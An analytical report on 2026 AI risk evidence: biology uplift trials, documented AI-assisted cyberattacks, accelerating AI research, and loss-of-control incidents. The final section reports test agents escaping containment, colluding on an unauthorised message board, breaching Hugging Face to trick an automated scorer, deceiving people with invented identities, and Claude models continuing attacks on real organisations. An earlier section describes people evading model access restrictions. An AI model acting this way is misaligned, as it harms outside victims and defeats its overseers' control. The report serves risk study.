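Two further trials appeared in February 2026. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve at a computer. Hong and colleagues had novices work in a laboratory on five tasks that model the process of making a virus.

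| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Work | Eight sets of biology problems | Five laboratory tasks |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest problems | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main result | Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate | 5.2% completed the main sequence with AI, 6.6% without |
| Range for the ratio | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

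In the computer-based trial, novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four problem sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI, so this result doesn't show that the novices had reached expert level. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not drawing on the models' full abilities.

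Hong and colleagues registered their trial's main measure in advance, and the staff who scored the samples did not know which group had produced them. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Only nine people completed the main sequence of three tasks, four with AI and five without, so AI could have greatly reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them.

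The team had planned for much higher success rates, about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so its finding of no significant difference is weak evidence that AI gave no help.

The partial results slightly favour AI. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis of all five tasks combined, which they added later, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a modest benefit, and a fivefold benefit looks very unlikely.

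One explanation for the gap between the two trials is tacit knowledge, know-how people acquire by watching and doing. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

Bad advice also contributed. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a reanalysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, examined participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task required participants to choose the right materials before starting the practical work. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 members of the AI group as choosing correctly, of whom only 12 completed the task. But many had requested several materials, only some of them right. By the end, just 29 were using a combination and method that could have worked.

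On this count, the success rate for the practical work could have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with the 21% (12 of 56) that the original figures implied. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so a new trial might find more uplift. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so better advice would probably remove only part of the difficulty.

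### Why companies added safeguards in 2025

AI companies had to decide on safeguards before these results existed. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added protections against theft of the model and attempts to trick it into giving dangerous help. Anthropic said it could "no longer confidently rule out" that its most advanced model would help people with a basic scientific background develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the decision drew partly on Anthropic's internal trials, in which AI notably improved novices' performance on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons.

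Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make a dangerous virus, but TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reported that the company was not certain. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model was below its threshold. In July 2025, OpenAI likewise applied its "High" safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer. It acknowledged that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

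Both companies acted because they could not show that their models were safe enough, which is a lower standard than proof of danger. This makes sense because unnecessary filters frustrate some legitimate biologists, whereas missing a real danger could contribute to many deaths. But the same argument could justify restricting almost any model, since it is very hard to prove that a model gives no dangerous help.

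Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial could use both Claude Opus 4 and o3, so the trial partly tested Anthropic's decision. The results make a dramatic effect on novices look unlikely, but they could not rule out a doubling of novices' success rate. The safeguards were still reasonable by the standard Anthropic had set itself. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* argues that companies should develop safeguards before any trial finds an urgent need for them.

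### Whether trials on novices predict real attacks

The laboratory trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants had a fully equipped and stocked laboratory and did not have to combine the tasks into one project. In other ways it was harder, because they had to stop after eight weeks and could not study outside the sessions or ask anyone for help. GovAI says it is not yet known whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, focuses on how far biosecurity test results are from an estimate of actual risk.

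*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience offers little protection against biological misuse because the simplest route requires only basic laboratory skills. If this is right, even a modest improvement in those skills could matter. The paper comes from SecureBio, which also contributed to Zhang and colleagues' trial and to the reanalysis of the laboratory results, so these three more worrying findings are less independent than they may appear.

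More uplift also wouldn't mean an equal increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak if a future version of the laboratory trial found fivefold uplift. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood. The forecasters had little historical data to draw on, but their answer shows that they expected other obstacles to remain.

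Another objection is that the most dangerous attackers may not be novices. Someone with training can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions, so AI may help them more than it helps novices. GovAI wants researchers to start designing trials for experts now.

The available information about real use also concerns trained scientists. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of researchers using Claude for work on pathogens or toxins that could serve either medicine or weapons. The researchers had bypassed Anthropic's restrictions on where people may use its models. In one case, filters had confined the researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help. In another, Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour.

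Experts disagreed about what these cases meant. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber of the Council on Strategic Risks called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that the cases alone are not enough to conclude that a secret weapons programme exists. Scientists might hide their location just to get the best tools for ordinary research.

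Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Anthropic withheld the names of the countries and institutions, did not claim that the researchers intended harm, and said the cases were not evidence of an imminent threat. The cases do show that some scientists doing sensitive work want these models enough to evade controls.

Studies have therefore demonstrated one part of the biological risk, that AI can greatly improve novices' answers to difficult biology questions. The only large laboratory trial suggests a modest and uncertain benefit. The claim that AI could enable an attack with mass casualties is still an inference.

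### Documented cyberattacks

Cyberattacks using AI have already had real victims. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) reports that hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude, which then did most of the work and reported back to them.

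The company's September 2026 report covers later cases, including espionage by a group linked to Russia and data theft by suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters. People directed the attacks in all three examples below, unlike in the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

| Attackers, according to Anthropic | Targets | Scale | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state-sponsored group | Technology and chemical companies, financial institutions, government agencies | About 30 targets and a small number of successful breaches | AI did 80–90% of the work, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign |
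| Russia-linked espionage group | Mainly Ukrainian and other European governments, diplomats and drone makers | More than 20 organisations targeted; over 300,000 identity records stolen from a North African agency | AI used at every stage, with much of the work automated |
| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Companies holding customer data, including software providers and an airline | Data from about 200 client organisations taken through a single software provider | In one theft of login data covering over 40 organisations, AI agents did nearly all of the work in about 34 hours |

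AI's share of the skill may have been smaller than its 80–90% share of the work, because choosing the targets and designing the system may have been the hardest parts. Claude also made mistakes, such as inventing login details and presenting public information as secret. Anthropic described these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Less experienced attackers have used AI too. Martin (2026) notes in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* that one group in the September report included two people identified as undergraduates at a Chinese university. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67.3% of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a law firm's summary of an earlier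 disclosure. That percentage covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so it doesn't measure the share of all cyberattacks that involve AI.

### Whether company disclosures overstate the threat

Almost all the details of these cases come from Anthropic, which sells the model. A dramatic account of what Claude can do might help the company's reputation for both ability and vigilance. Anthropic first wrote that the AI in the 2025 campaign had made thousands of requests per second, and a day later corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second".

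The company also says it chose its September cases because they were notable and new, so they are a poor guide to typical misuse. Martin points out that the report gives no broad figures for the scale of misuse. Bengio and colleagues do not provide a fully independent check, because their finding that attackers use AI in real operations also relies on security analyses by AI companies.

Some evidence still supports the central claims. The September report includes technical traces that security teams can compare with their own records, and Microsoft had described part of the Russia-linked campaign two months earlier. Microsoft's account supports the claim that the attacks happened, but Anthropic is still the main source for what AI contributed to them.

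Companies can also understate the problem, because each one sees only its own users and may not detect every case of misuse. David Agranovich, who works on security at Google, warned that companies will stop sharing such cases if nobody encourages or requires them to. Disclosure can bring bad publicity, which gives companies a motive to say less.

AI-assisted cyberattacks have thus caused recorded harm, but how much worse AI made them is much less clear. Anthropic judges uplift by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, but it has no comparison group of the same hackers working without AI. Martin notes that stolen passwords, deceptive messages and software flaws remain central to successful attacks, as they were before AI. Studies of biological misuse do have comparison groups, but no AI-assisted biological attack has been recorded. A cyberattack that causes mass deaths also remains a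 speculative risk, since the recorded cases involve spying, theft and extortion.

### Whether defenders gain as much as attackers

Anthropic's main argument for continuing to release capable models is that defenders need them. In 2025 it said that the abilities that made Claude useful to attackers also made it "crucial for cyber defense", and that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the espionage campaign.

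Anthropic's 2026 report is less reassuring. The Russia-linked group used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to alter any they detected. Defenders could once slow attackers down by publishing a way to detect their tools, but Anthropic now says that capable attackers can, at least in theory, adapt faster than defenders can respond.

Martin reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier models would transform both attack and defence within months. Neither the warning nor Anthropic's examples establish which side gains more. Finding out would require, for instance, comparing how quickly attackers exploit new flaws with how quickly defenders fix them. The answer probably also varies by organisation, since a large bank can use AI to find and repair weaknesses, while a small hospital may not have the staff to install the repairs.

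Restricting access can favour defenders, because trusted users can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its models Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the general public and released Claude Fable 5 with tighter limits on sensitive biological research. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group first. In June the US Commerce Department also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

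Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers. This is encouraging, but it could be partly because fewer people have access to Mythos, or because the company missed some misuse.

One company's restrictions can also send users to other companies' models. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave researchers in blocked countries covert access to Claude. The operator returned within days and later modified the platform so that biology requests Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models.

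## Sudden jumps in capability

A sudden capability jump is a gain that is larger or earlier than developers and forecasters expected, and it gives developers less warning of danger. Before Anthropic added protections against biological misuse in May 2025, its tests had shown models getting closer to a dangerous level, and the protections were ready when the company could no longer rule the danger out. A jump causes harm only indirectly, for example by giving a criminal a better tool or by producing a system that people cannot stop.

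A sudden jump in capability reduces the time people have to prepare. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to replace its old software, and experts expect that AI models capable of breaking into it will arrive in two years. If the hospital starts now, it will finish with six months to spare. But if progress is twice as fast as expected, those models will arrive after one year and the hospital will be exposed for six months.

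Unpredictable advances were a separate theme at Bletchley Park. The International AI Safety Report instead treats them as something that makes other risks harder to manage, while company frameworks set a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* explains that some economic models predict that automating this research could compress many years of progress into months. Research acceleration is a more practical category than unpredictable advances because a company can measure the pace of its research. It is also narrower, since a jump could also come from a new training method or from a user who finds a clever way to connect an existing model to other software.

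### Whether abilities appear abruptly

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. One of their examples was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, even as the computing power used to train them grew many times over. A version with 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, did much better. If dangerous abilities develop like this, finding none in one model is weak evidence that the next will lack them too.

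Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that some of these jumps come from the choice of measure. The usual score for arithmetic gives no credit unless every digit is right. When they instead counted the wrong digits, the same family of models improved steadily with size. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, they found that over 92% of apparent emergent abilities occurred under two measures, neither of which gives partial credit. They also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities abruptly by scoring them strictly.

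For example, suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right and has the same chance of success at each step. Its chance of completing the task is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power. At 90% accuracy per step, that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

| Accuracy per step | Average number of errors in ten steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
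| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

A model whose accuracy per step rises from 50% to 80% has become much better, but the share of tasks it completes rises only from almost zero to 11%. Raising accuracy per step to 95% then increases that share to 60%. The average number of errors falls steadily throughout.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that all-or-nothing scoring could disguise gradual improvement, but doubted that it explained everything because they also saw abrupt gains on multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and colleagues did not rule out that language models can gain an ability abruptly. The dispute leaves open how many jumps are real, but it gives good reason to distrust a jump that appears under only one strict measure.

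### What the arithmetic means for danger

A jump caused by the choice of measure can still be harmful, because many real tasks are all-or-nothing. If stealing a company's data takes ten steps, an attacker who fails at the ninth steals nothing. Raising the success rate for each step from 80% to 95% makes completed thefts more than five times as common.

Testers can see a model improving much earlier if they score each step of an attack instead of recording only completed attacks, which will show little until the danger is close. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, for example, too few novices finished to show whether AI helped, but the AI group did slightly better on the intermediate steps.

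Scoring the steps works only if testers know what the steps are. The calculation also assumes that the steps are equally hard and that an error at one doesn't affect the others. In practice one step, such as obtaining a restricted material, may be far harder than the rest, and good scores on the other nine would then make the risk look greater than it is.

The calculation also assumes that errors are never corrected, whereas an AI agent can often check its work. If an agent with 90% accuracy per step learns to notice and fix half of its errors, its accuracy rises to 95% and its chance of completing the task rises from 35% to 60%. Better checking can therefore produce a jump in capability without any new knowledge of hacking or biology.

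Small gains in reliability can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete. At 90% accuracy per step, a model has an even chance of completing six or seven steps in a row. At 95%, that rises to about 13. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, which may help explain why forecasts of how long AI agents can work have gone wrong so quickly.

### How forecasts have done

METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes about half the time, based on how many hours the task would take a human expert. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, predicted 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of roughly 15 to 40 hours. By early March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026), because a model released only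 two and a half months after the previous leader had reached about 12 hours. The historical trend had been a little less than two doublings a year. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because METR had few tasks long enough to test the best models.

An earlier set of forecasts was more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared survey answers with the results for several benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The median forecast was about right for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, and for a test of AI research engineering. It was too low for simple computer tasks, where forecasters predicted 60% and the actual score was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

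Forecasters can therefore be accurate over a year on some measures. But their worst miss in that survey concerned hacking, where preparing late has especially serious consequences.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether AI progress is speeding up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about 15 interviews, and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

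METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks are those that a computer can grade, such as a programming problem with a known correct result. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic adapted from one by the research organisation Epoch AI, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these figures for progress since October 2025:

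| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, though 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it |

The figure of 1.4 has at least two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The public evidence makes some acceleration likely, but it supports the exact figure of two less strongly.

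A company may see steady, faster progress where the public sees a sudden jump, because the company also sees the unreleased models in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one large step, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and otherwise an unchanged pace. Recent data from internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation much harder to defend.

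The result surprised experts. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

METR's evidence has a serious gap, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of what METR had found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the parts that matter most. Anthropic said it withheld confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible, since a description of which research methods work best would help its competitors and might speed up the whole industry.

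There are some reasons to trust it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and could disclose that the company had removed evidence. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. These arrangements make bias less likely but don't let anyone else check the calculations.

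### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the change. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR also found no bottlenecks to further progress. AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that it might soon be able to.

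If AI did cause most of the acceleration, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons as follows:

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software side speeds up, it has to more than double for overall progress to double. For instance, if each had contributed half of the old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast.
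2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so they cannot double software progress just by working twice as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of computing power for experiments is unchanged, labour has to increase by the square of the desired speed-up. A two- to threefold gain in software progress then requires four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers find the easiest improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra's rough estimate for now is tenfold.

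Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold gain, which is close to Cotra's answer but only weakly confirms it. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey about AI use, partly because it is hard to get accurate answers to such questions.

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation is based on a short trend and assumes that obstacles such as scarce computing power won't slow the process. METR's finding about bottlenecks is relevant to that assumption, but the material Anthropic removed includes the evidence for the finding.

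In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) disputes how much of the speed-up to credit to AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but researchers also use compute for experiments, and a company has a strong incentive to give them more of it when they become more productive. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and research compute to the power of 0.45. Doubling software progress would then take about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stayed fixed, or twice as much of both. Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

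This objection weakens the 80% figure more than it weakens the concern about acceleration. If AI makes researchers so productive that their employer buys them more computing power, AI is still an indirect cause of the extra experiments. The distinction matters more for policy. As Tadepalli concludes, governments could slow progress by restricting computing power if experiments need so much of it.

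### The threshold Anthropic met by expectation

Anthropic has changed its threshold for accelerated research. In March 2025 it divided the threshold into two levels: AI that could fully automate entry-level research work, and AI that could dramatically accelerate progress. Under the policy in force since July 2026, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. A doubling in the pace of progress also meets it, if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company needs only to "observe or expect" the doubling.

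Over the following months Anthropic's public position changed quickly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reported acceleration of less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | Its filing for a stock market listing warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold |
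| 5 November | METR published its assessment |
| 9 November | Anthropic said its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain |
| 10 November | It announced in an amended filing that it had met the threshold |

The last two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

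METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already questioned the August figure. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from numbers in the private version of Anthropic's report. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true but gave readers little idea how close the factor was to 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the July models were low.

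There is a good case for including expectations, because benchmark scores appear after the research that produced them, and a company that waits for a clear trend may act many months late. Anthropic admitted that it had once missed an acceleration in this way. But outsiders cannot test an expectation they haven't seen, and in its filing Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

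Anthropic's motives don't settle whether its forecast is right. A company about to sell shares has some reason to emphasise rapid progress, since investors might welcome it. But Anthropic also warned that it might lose track of parts of its own research, and companies can face legal action over misleading statements in share-sale filings.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. According to GovAI, the company commits to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of planned safety work. Zinner describes plans to record critical AI development activity, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test models more thoroughly for misalignment. These measures are suited to the danger of research moving too fast for people to follow, but they may not be enough if the pace itself is dangerous.

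### Preparing for an unknown harm

A record of surprises is a good reason to prepare earlier than forecasts suggest. When a safeguard takes a year to build and experts expect to need it in two, developers should start now rather than wait a year if progress may be twice as fast as expected. They might lose some money by building it too early, but people would be unprotected if it came too late. It is harder to say how much cost such uncertain forecasts can justify, and that question became a central part of the dispute in autumn 2026.

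An unexpected jump in capability is a poor guide to which safeguards to build. The index behind METR's estimate combines many abilities, so a rise in it doesn't show whether models have become better at designing viruses, finding software flaws or doing office work, each of which would call for different preparations. Some measures help in almost any case, such as testing models more often, protecting them against theft and releasing them in stages. Others, such as filters on biology questions or retraining for office workers, need evidence about the specific harm they address.

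Expectations about AI's effects outside a computer can also be too high. Far fewer novices completed Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial than the team had planned for, although models were already doing very well on written biology questions. Models have improved since then, but nobody can predict a new trial's results from benchmark scores.

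## Loss of control: the 2026 Hugging Face breach

In 2023 the participants at Bletchley Park treated loss of control mainly as a future possibility, because they considered existing systems "relatively easily controlled". In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to do this. The breach did limited damage, and people disagree about whether it was an early loss of control or a security failure involving unusual software.

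### What OpenAI's models did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. When it disclosed the breach, the company acknowledged that it had switched off some of its product safeguards to measure the models' full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). It had meant to keep the models off the internet, but they gained access and used it to attack Hugging Face.

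In an August technical report, OpenAI said the agents ran code on 41 of the server units that handle Hugging Face's datasets, downloaded four private collections of code, and obtained login credentials and some internal data. They also used four accounts on other companies' services without permission. OpenAI said the breach did not affect its own customers' data. According to The Record, Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its security team tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but the models' safety filters, which are meant to prevent misuse, blocked some of the work.

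OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on six days at the company and about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep separate, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack, more than half of those on the board but only a few per cent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

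OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to obtain the test's solutions. But the investigators found that most of the agents on the message board had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks mattered. The 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

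The dates below come from OpenAI's report and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training began leaving one another messages and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to similar activity during an ExploitGym test. They advised that the test did not need to stop |
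| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a piece of internal software, and took it offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed with new protections |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents entered parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
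| 20 July | OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed this publicly |

### Anthropic's three cases and the wider count

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), staff reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that Claude had entered the systems of three real organisations in a total of six runs. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

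| Model | What it did | What it did when the target appeared to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login credentials from a company and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data | Identified the system as real in all four runs, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used a security company's credentials to go further into its systems | Concluded that it was still in a simulation, and continued |
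| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considers these cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. This is mostly fair, since Anthropic had given its models false information and then set them a hacking task. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying its target as a real company. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions, so other cases may remain undiscovered.

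OpenAI's breach was not the first time that a model under test had attacked a stranger's systems, since Anthropic's earliest case dates from April. OpenAI had called its breach "unprecedented", which may be true of its scale. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) reports that agents in the institute's tests invented human identities to deceive people, and that OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki in May and used it as a message board.

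*Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. The total includes failed attempts and tests in which companies had tried to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies. Even a low rate of such behaviour can produce a large total over many runs. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in which it could not otherwise complete the task, and at that rate a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts.

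Some incidents affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website and posted online 53 images from ChatGPT users. The company paused training of its most capable models, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face breach was still the most severe incident it had seen.

### Whether this was a loss of control

The UN's scientific panel on AI published a brief about the breach on 21 September. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that three conditions had come together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The agents' goal was to fool the scorer, they could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and OpenAI's precautions were too weak to stop them.

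These conditions closely match the tendency, abilities and opportunity listed in the International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio also led. Each is a matter of degree. In July they were strong enough to produce a break-in lasting a few days, but that doesn't show they were close to producing something worse.

The panel separates what the breach shows from what might follow. It finds that current training methods can lead agents to adopt unintended goals, knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal what they do. It also examines how the same mechanisms could create more serious risks in more capable agents. According to its summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel does not estimate how likely severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It also does not treat this uncertainty as a sign that people will stay in control.

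The panel's independence is in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the panel has close ties to donors who financed the companies it assessed. Readers therefore have reason to check the panel's judgements carefully, but its account of events relies on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on the outside investigation, all of which they can consult.

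Whether the breach counts as a loss of control depends on the definition.

| Source | What counts | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel, 2026 | Humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system | Yes, at least until 20 July, because OpenAI had not constrained the agents and did not know what they were doing |
| UK discussion paper, 2023 | People gradually hand over decisions, or an AI system actively reduces human control | Partly, because the agents got around controls, but in order to pass a test |
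| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | Severe scenarios in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible | No, because OpenAI could still shut the models down |
| California's SB 53 | A model evades its developer or user and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because the harm was far too small |

The UN panel's definition is the most useful for detecting problems early, because it covers failures that people can still correct. But it also makes the term easier to misread, because someone who hears that an official panel has found the conditions for "loss of control" may imagine the severe scenarios in the International AI Safety Report.

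Verma (2026) distinguishes containment from control in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*. A sealed computer contains an agent even if the agent ignores its instructions, whereas control means that the agent respects its instructions, even when it has full internet access. OpenAI's containment failed repeatedly between May and July. Its control over what the agents would attempt was weak throughout, and the containment failures made this dangerous to others.

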